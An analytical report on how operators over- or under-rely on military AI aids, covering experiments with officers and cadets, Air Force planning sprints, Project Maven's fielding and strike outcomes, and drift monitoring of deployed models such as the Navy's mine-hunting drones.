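An operator who accepts all 100 outputs makes 66 correct decisions and catches none of the 34 errors. If a tester records only the share of correct decisions, that operator gets the same score as one who examined every image, accepted 46 of the 66 correct outputs and rejected 20 of the 34 wrong ones.

| Operator's practice | Right outputs accepted (of 66) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 34) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
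|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Accepts scores of 0.9, rejects 0.6 | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| Examines each image | 46 | 20 | 66 |

The operator in the second row has the lowest total accuracy because most of the outputs scored 0.6 are right. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong output does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the first operator's mistakes do 170 units of harm, the second's 114 and the third's 90. A commander who looked only at total accuracy would then wrongly rank the first operator above the second.

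A tester can also subtract the percentage of wrong outputs that an operator accepts from the percentage of right outputs the operator accepts. An operator who accepts everything scores 100 − 100, or zero, and one who accepts four outputs in five at random also scores zero on average. The operator who examines each image scores 70 − 41, or 29 percentage points. The score rises only when operators distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If a warning makes an operator reject more outputs of both kinds, the operator will catch more errors, but the score will change little.

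Chen and colleagues had sorted operators' responses in a similar way, using terms from signal detection theory. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection. They added a case that a simple count of rejections leaves out, in which the operator overrides a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong answer. An analyst who changes "military truck" to "fuel tanker" when the vehicle is a hay lorry has spotted the error but has still sent the maintainers a bad label.

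Another useful measure is how often operators check an aid's advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) recorded this alongside the accuracy and speed of participants' decisions. Verification rates can reveal over-reliance before it does any harm, because an operator who has stopped checking will still make correct decisions as long as the aid is right.

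### Trust on a questionnaire

Defence testers often ask users how much they trust a system, which is easier than counting their decisions. One common questionnaire is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for which Wojton and colleagues published an initial validation in 2020. Users rate nine statements from one to seven. Some statements concern how well users think they understand the system and its limits, and the rest concern how well they think it performs. It helps to keep the two scores separate, because it is a warning sign when users rate performance highly but admit they don't understand the limits.

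TOAST can't show whether users' trust is deserved. To find out, a tester has to compare their answers with the system's measured performance in the same conditions, as the Department of Defense advises, and with what users did with its outputs. In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods for such comparisons.

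*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the most detailed recent study of what officers say they trust. In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, each person rates several descriptions whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate the effect of each feature. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which varied in nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation.

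The officers' average trust, on a scale from zero to one, rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. They also trusted systems more when a person kept some control and when the purpose was something other than strikes, with averages of 0.68 for gathering intelligence and 0.66 for protecting forces. International regulation raised trust too. When Lushenko showed people the same description twice, their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time, so the ratings were not careless.

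These preferences are reasonable, but the gap between moderate and maximum precision is less than half a point on the five-point scale the officers used. More importantly, the officers read about each system's precision in a description and never saw any output. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers in his survey made no such decision. The results show a good deal about which systems senior officers would welcome, but not whether the same officers could tell a precise system from an imprecise one by looking at its output on a screen.

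### Advice to the public and to cadets

Horowitz and Kahn observed behaviour in an experiment they ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

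Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an initial answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read that the source either had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

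The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). Both figures understate the risk because they include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have made this error. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

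The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but it is hard to say why. They had also done much better when practising the task, getting 77 per cent right against the public's 52 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers. The gap in resisting bad advice remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were volunteers from one course, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their design also could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act without a prompt.

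The other half of the result is probably overstated. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and that both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. They counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it. But the analysis covers 516 of the about 524 easier rounds in which the 236 cadets would have had AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then be counted as averse to algorithms. Some aversion is likely, but the true rate is probably much lower than 44 per cent.

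The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when a note said the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it said the source was still in testing. Among the young, university-educated members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The note was no guide to accuracy in the experiment, because well-tested sources were wrong as often as the others, though relying more on a well-tested source would ordinarily be good judgement. An armed service that puts "extensively tested" on a screen should expect its officers to act on it, even in conditions where the model has not been tested, such as on a snowy road.

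In the full 2022 sample, the relationship between knowledge of AI and automation bias resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance before longer training reduces it.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has run the most realistic recent experiments, though it designed them mainly to test speed. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools beside the battle managers who will use them. Battle managers direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. The Air Force ran three sprints in 2025.

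In the first, crews worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new prototypes, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made alone. This order makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because the crews had already practised on one scenario before using it.

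The second sprint was about choosing the best weapon to destroy a given target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and their faults were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. A reviewer needs more expertise to catch such faults than to catch absurd ones. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and mentioned one case in which a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The War Zone's *Air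 Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the contrast between Claude's caution and the press release. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had many faults.

The volume of outputs is as much of a problem for an operator as their accuracy. Henley reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who reviewed one company's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be faulty.

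The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the figure that the Air Force has publicised most. Seven teams, six of them from companies, built tools for American, British and Canadian crews. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes to make their plans, while the tools took less than a minute.

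Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave most of these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and deliberately put the crews under stress. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people half forgot under pressure, whereas the company behind the winning tool had rewritten the material beforehand so that its software could read it. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists between a problem and a plan that units can carry out. The experiment also compared the best of several tools with people in general.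 The 97 per cent is a real achievement by that tool on those problems, but the 48 per cent does not show the normal standard of Air Force planning.

Henley also writes that the crews' trust in AI rose steadily during the sprint. The evidence is participants' own statements. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had arrived sceptical, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they had increased her trust because they gave her a starting point. The published results do not include how often crews accepted valid plans or rejected faulty ones, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the crews' increased trust matched the AI's reliability. The organisers could find out fairly easily by mixing plans with known faults in with valid ones and counting how many of each the crews accept.

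That count becomes more important as tools improve. If 97 per cent of plans were valid, a crew would receive about one faulty plan in every 33 and might finish a whole exercise without seeing one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger version of the experiments, called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund said in July that the analysis was still under way and that early trends again showed faster decisions. A two-week sprint that ended by September put a Space Force officer in charge of a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the sprint's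 research lead as saying that the workload data supported the idea that both services face the same decision problems. Measuring workload is useful because tired people check less, but low workload can also mean that the crew has stopped checking.

### Displays under time pressure

The main evidence for better displays comes from experiments on RoboLeader's short reasons, Mercado's planning display and the cadets' response to a sentence about testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

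Sceptics can answer that verification takes time and that military users of AI have less and less of it. Helldin's participants classified targets better but more slowly, and Stowers's students also did better but took longer with their plans. A targeting cell working at the pace Army leaders want has little time for verification. Adding information to the screen also takes up some of the operator's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey had traced over-reliance to divided attention. On this view, a commander who shortens the time for a decision determines how much operators check, whatever the designer puts on the display.

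The objection is strong against displays that give people more to read, but weaker against displays that save them work. The West Point cadets had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft and still seldom followed wrong advice, because they knew which three features to look for and could see them. The extra levels did not slow Mercado's students down. An analyst could likewise take in the mark "untested in snow" at a glance, but she would not read a page on the model's training data. From the mark, she would learn only when to look harder. She would still need a picture good enough to settle the question and time to look at it. At the pace of the second DASH sprint she would have neither, and the developers would have to make the software offer fewer options.

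## Project Maven and feedback from its users, 2017 to 2024

The Air Force's sprints gave crews a tool for a couple of weeks and recorded what they did with it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, gave unfinished models to analysts working on real operations and relied on their reactions to improve the models. Much of what the public knows about the results comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. The Pentagon keeps the programme's budget secret and has for years exempted it from freedom of information requests. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, praises its neutrality but says Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

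### Why the Pentagon started with drone video

American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. According to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a team of analysts working round the clock could review only a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of their work was counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

AI experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said in May 2017 that the team had to solve a manageable problem and "show early wins" before trying anything harder, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, had approved the project after a $120,000 demonstration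 of a model that a start-up had trained to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the project day to day until late 2021. In mid-2017 he said that the first models would look for 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. But Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. That undercuts the reason for starting with drone video, which was that mistakes would do little harm, because a mislabelled car can get people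 killed if a commander acts on the label.

### Six versions in eight days

People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training set. During the labelling, developers showed rough versions of the models to analysts who knew drone video from the war against Islamic State. Allen says these users quickly told the developers when they were on the wrong track.

The first models reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project got its money. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes a trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, using video from a small drone called the ScanEagle. Maven's software drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings, and a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur placed them on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. The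 model was right about 60 per cent of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80 per cent just over a week in. The team had revised it six times in about eight days.

Shanahan explained that the training footage differed from what the drones filmed at a new site, which might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. When the model mislabeled something, the analyst corrected the label, which helped the model learn. He considered the first five days at a new site especially important for this tuning.

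His account doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the analysts' corrections. Engineers can also raise a threshold or switch off a troublesome object class, which takes far less time than retraining. A model tuned to one place may also do badly in another. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Manson's book puts the first generation's detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures are compatible with Shanahan's if most of the improvement was local. Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, and five days of tuning at each would have taken more than 300 days of work.

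Cukor's decision to field minimally tested systems in real wars was one of his most controversial. Manson reports that Cukor argued nothing else would improve the technology or give a new generation of fighters the trust and know-how to use it. He had a good case that fielding would improve the technology, because archive footage can't show developers everything a new site contains. His claim about trust and know-how is more doubtful. Analysts who work with a bad model may learn to ignore it, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, and then they stop sending corrections too.

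### Complaints from Somalia

Operators in Somalia ignored Maven. The project had sent its models in December 2017 to Baledogle, an airfield that US special forces used. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention and partly because a team member knew a commander there.

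The software worked poorly with the older systems at the base, and the boxes it drew around objects flickered. The model processed each frame of video separately, so a box vanished in any frame where the model missed the object. If a model finds a truck in 70 per cent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box will be missing from nine frames every second. The model also picked up everything in view, whether or not the analysts wanted it. The analysts soon stopped using the software, and the operators disconnected it.

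Correcting labels would not have solved either problem. When a box is right but flickers, the analyst has no wrong label to fix, and an engineer has to change the display to hold the box steady. Maven found out what was wrong by sending a contractor who understood the analysts' work. The contractor worked among the analysts as what Manson calls free labour, persuaded them to try the models again and helped adjust how they used them. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon carried on the shoulder.

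Attitudes began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, according to Kraus. The incident gave analysts a good reason to look at the model's boxes but little basis for deciding how far to trust them, because nobody could count the people whom both the model and the screeners had missed.

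These accounts seem to conflict with Allen's December 2017 report that Maven was getting "strong praise" from its users. The users at the Middle Eastern site may have had a better experience than those in Somalia. Allen also wrote within weeks of the first deployment, while Manson asked people years later, when they had less reason to protect the project.

Maven also had trouble keeping the engineers who knew how to fix faults that analysts might report in its models. Google, an early supplier of its algorithms, let its contract end in 2019 after employees protested. Another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

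### The Maven Smart System screen

At first, units displayed Maven's boxes in whatever software they already used to watch drone footage. Cukor wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that this decision was controversial within Cukor's own team. In 2018, he began working on prototypes with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others, and Palantir's became the Maven Smart System.

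A user starts with a map that combines many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue marks friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*.

Next, the user checks the label, and can compare the drone picture with radar or other intelligence on the same map. Before Maven, analysts might have had to consult several disconnected systems, or paper printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was roughly right, the single map could help analysts catch errors as well as work faster, provided commanders let them spend the saved time on checking.

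Once the user selects a target, an algorithm recommends and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it. The user compares these options, orders the strike and watches the result on the same video feeds. The system can also store the battle damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process had previously required people to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

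Maven's developers told Manson about a decision cycle that had involved people at six points. She told Hendrix that with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of these, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. One officer told her about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A maintainer reading the log of that session would not be able to tell whether the model had been right each time or the officer had stopped looking.

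### Soldiers and engineers in Scarlet Dragon

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, began testing the system in late 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It had held at least ten rounds when Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Probasco, whose team interviewed participants and attended a development exercise in June 2023, says each series began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. The corps timed its 90-day development cycle to match regular exercises, so soldiers found out quickly whether a change had worked.

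Company engineers collected the soldiers' complaints and taught them to use the system. At first, soldiers doubted that AI could help the artillery at all, and one told an interviewer that it didn't work. With experience, their doubts became more specific. In one case, they noticed without a formal test that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they told the developers, who improved it for different conditions.

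The corps could also replace a supplier that did poorly. At least 21 companies took part, and the contractor ECS Federal brought them in and let them go as needed. The programme sometimes gave two or more companies the same task to compare their approaches. Another company, MORSE, ran continuous testing. General Erik Kurilla, who led the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets rather than by whether the developers met software milestones.

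This solved Maven's problem in Somalia, because a soldier with a complaint could show it to someone able to fix it. Repeating the arrangement everywhere would be expensive. Some companies worked on the project at a loss, and Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so one engineer for every 20 users would have meant more than a thousand engineers.

Probasco's best-known finding is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history. Probasco does not define "performance", so the comparison could be about the number of targets, the time taken for each one or something else. She reports no error rates for either cell. CSIS quotes the finding as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity but adds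 no measurement of its own.

The head counts may also cover different work. The 20 soldiers relied on company engineers, image labellers and agencies that supplied satellite data, who were not necessarily included in the count. An exercise also lacks some of the hardest parts of a war, such as an enemy who hides among civilians. Besides computer vision, the soldiers had also gained direct access to satellite data and a digital system for approvals, either of which could save a great deal of labour even if the models were mediocre. The finding is good evidence that a small team with the whole system can do work that once took a very large staff. It does not measure how often that team chose the wrong target, although exercise organisers could have done so fairly easily because they know where the practice targets are.

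### Which actions are known to reach a model

Public accounts show that some corrections and complaints from users led to new versions of Maven's models. For most actions users now take on the screen, these accounts describe the action but not what happens to the record of it.

| User action | What public accounts establish | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a label during the first trial, 2017 | Corrections helped the model learn; the team revised it six times in about eight days | How many corrections the team used, and how much they helped |
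| Telling an engineer about a fault, from 2020 | Developers improved an algorithm that did badly in changing weather | How much its accuracy rose |
| Validating or rejecting a label in the Maven Smart System | Users can do it from the main screen | Whether the answer becomes training data |
| Switching off an algorithm | Soldiers did so when accuracy fell | Whether the system records when and why |
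| Choosing a weapon from the ranked list | An algorithm proposes and ranks the options | Whether users' choices change later rankings |
| Storing a damage assessment | The system can hold it | Whether anyone compares it with the original detection |

The last row may be the most important, because developers could use a damage assessment to correct the label on the original image. Manson was told that every piece of data carries a tag, so investigators can trace it through the system. If so, Maven already has much of what it needs to compare damage assessments with the original labels, but somebody still has to make the comparison and send the result to the people who train the models.

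### The accuracy figures of 2024

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from an early 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson about the 18th Airborne Corps. The system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow.

A single percentage of this kind could be the system's precision or its recall. If it was the recall, 40 of every 100 real objects had no box for an operator to check. The comparison also treats people and the model as rivals, whereas on Maven a person usually reviews what the model has found.

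Suppose that the 60 per cent figure was the model's precision and that a reviewer judges each box correctly 84 per cent of the time. Out of 100 boxes, the reviewer will accept about 50 of the 60 right ones and 6 of the 40 wrong ones, so about 11 per cent of the accepted boxes will be wrong. If snow cuts the model's precision to 30 per cent, the same reviewer will accept about 25 right boxes and 11 wrong ones. The share of accepted boxes that are wrong will rise to about 31 per cent, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. Snow would probably make the reviewer's job harder too.

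These figures describe the system as it was more than two years ago. CSIS writes that its performance has since improved dramatically "by all accounts", but the figures officials have released since then mainly measure speed. An official at NGA told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. These numbers don't measure how many of the targets were correctly identified. Manson also warns that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it, according to GZERO Media (2026). A better model would offset some of that loss, but nobody outside the programme can tell how much.

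### Did Maven make strikes more precise?

Supporters of military AI have long argued that it makes strikes more precise. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Special Operations Command Employs AI and Machine Learning to Improve Operations*, a report on a talk about special operations, credits Maven with making bomb targeting more accurate. One member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he had seen kill friendly troops in 2011. The argument is plausible, since a model doesn't get tired and may detect a person a screener has missed, but it needs evidence from actual strikes.

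Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, looked for that evidence in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published with The Intercept in November 2026, compared alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars counted 64 strikes before December 2017 and 153 afterwards, that the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and that the share of strikes followed by reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

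Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of 0.52 deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence of a real change. If the fractions stand for about 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

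Changes other than Maven could explain the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces striking there needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules therefore applied to only part of the period before Maven. Airwars also can't tell which strikes used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. In addition, the special operators had disconnected Maven's software for some of the time the study counts as "after".

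So the study cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, and The Intercept's article accepts that other factors contributed. But the study's figures show no sign that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, which counts against confident claims that it did. The figures also fit one way that better detection could increase total harm. If a system finds more targets, commanders may order more strikes, and more civilians can die even if each strike is as careful as before.

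A correct detection can also contribute to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection would count as a success in a test of the model, because there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was in judging who was inside, and correcting the model's label would not prevent similar mistakes.

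To find out whether AI makes strikes more precise, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same place and period. The military may not have the records for this comparison. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, which Airwars calls the first such public declaration about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But on the use of AI in those strikes, Central Command later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

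## Monitoring and retraining fielded models since 2020

The engineers who worked beside soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could hear about a failing algorithm at once. Engineers cannot accompany a model inside an underwater drone, so the armed forces have begun to buy software that monitors models remotely and shortens the time between a fault and a new version. The industry calls this work machine learning operations, or MLOps. One of the better-documented military examples comes from the US Navy's mine hunters.

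### What a dashboard can show

A monitoring dashboard is a page of charts for the team that maintains a model. Software can fill in much of it without anyone checking what the images show, by logging the model's version, the delay between an image and its output, the number of detections per hour and any images that failed to load. The team can use these figures to catch many ordinary faults, such as a drone still running last year's version or a camera that has stopped sending pictures.

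The software can also compare new images with the training images, by brightness or sharpness for instance, and chart the model's confidence scores over time. If the average score for "military truck" falls from 0.85 to 0.70 in a week, something has changed, but the maintainer can't tell from the chart whether fog has come in, the drones are flying higher or the latest version computes its scores differently. A steady average doesn't prove that the model is still accurate, since it can give high scores to wrong labels.

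Measuring precision and recall still requires people to check images. A chart labelled "accuracy" is only as current as the last batch they checked, so the date and size of that batch belong next to the number.

### A drift alert and its limits

One common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to see whether new loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a scoring model. The maintainer sorts the data into categories and compares the share in each category then and now:

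PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

Here p_j is the share of the reference data in category j, and q_j is the share of the new data in the same category. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's training images show daylight, 30 per cent dusk and 10 per cent night, while the shares in this week's images are 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

daylight: (0.40 − 0.60) × ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.081

dusk: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0

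night: (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 0.220

PSI = 0.081 + 0 + 0.220 = 0.30

A population stability index (PSI) under 0.10 is usually taken to mean little change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and images. A correction by Yurdakul and Naranjo multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m) for samples of size n and m. With three categories, chance alone would push the result above about 6.0 only 5 per cent of the time.

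If the reference set holds 1,000 images and this week's split of 40, 30 and 30 per cent comes from only ten, the corrected figure is about 3.0, which could easily be chance. If it comes from 200 images, the figure is about 50, and the change is real. With 10,000 images in each set, if night images rise from 10 to 12 per cent and daylight images fall by the same amount, the PSI is just 0.004 but the corrected figure is about 22, so the test would confirm a change that hardly matters.

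Small batches cause the opposite problem. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), a simulated monitor compared daily batches of census records with the data they came from, so there was no drift to find. With an alarm threshold of 0.2 and batches of 50 records, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With batches of 200, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days in 30. Ba's mathematics explains most of this. With ten categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, in a batch of 50. Singh monitored 14 features, so at least one was almost certain to exceed the threshold. A small unit that sends back a few dozen images a day could set off alarms constantly, and its maintainers would learn to ignore them, as air-defence crews learn to ignore a radar alarm that is nearly always false.

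Even a correct alert shows only that the inputs have changed. If the model works as well at night as by day, it needs no repair despite the PSI of 0.30. Accuracy can also collapse without an alert. If an army starts moving its troops in ordinary farm lorries, the images will look the same as before, but the label "civilian lorry" will often be misleading.

The better monitors try to allow for harmless change. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial product whose designers wanted to estimate how likely it was that new data came from a source within a chosen distance of the baseline. Someone still has to choose that distance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the reference period contains no drift by definition, so a team has no examples for setting the threshold until drift has happened. *A critical review of existing and new population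 stability testing procedures* (2023) covers the work of Du Pisanie and Visagie, who argue that it is more useful to ask whether the change is large enough to harm the predictions. Nobody can answer that from the inputs alone, so an alert is best treated as a reason to have people check some images.

### Project AMMO

Navies increasingly search for mines with underwater drones that scan the seabed using sonar and cameras. Sailors used to go through the recordings to tell explosives from fish traps. According to Bloomberg, AI models had mostly taken over this task by 2024, and sailors reviewed the images the drones sent. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii and that enemies keep changing their tactics. The Navy needed up to six months to update a model.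 One reason, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), was that software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance.

In 2022 DIU and the Navy's Expeditionary Missions office started Project AMMO, usually expanded as Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations. They chose five companies from 30 proposals: Arize AI, Domino, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. According to ExecutiveBiz, these companies supplied the tools for tracking and updating models. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the target recognition models.

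If a drone's model was trained on images of sandy seabeds and the drone is sent to survey a rocky one, monitoring should reveal the mismatch. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes software that converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and plots the embeddings as points on a two-dimensional map. The rocky images would form a cluster far from any training images, and the software can send an alert. The map doesn't show whether the model has mistaken rocks for mines, so a person has to check the images in the cluster. Arize's tool also groups images, which helps developers spot new kinds of target.

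To retrain an underwater drone's model, the team needs the images the drone collects. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so the drone has to surface or return to its boat before it can send much data. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists efficient data return among the project's requirements, along with monitoring, rapid retraining and fitting models to particular hardware.

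People must then label the new images before a developer can retrain the model with them. The accounts of AMMO describe this step least well. Sailors review images during missions, but neither DIU nor the companies explain whether a sailor's decision becomes a training label or someone ashore labels the image again. Weights & Biases provided software that tracks versions of the data and the models, so a developer can find out which images went into a faulty version.

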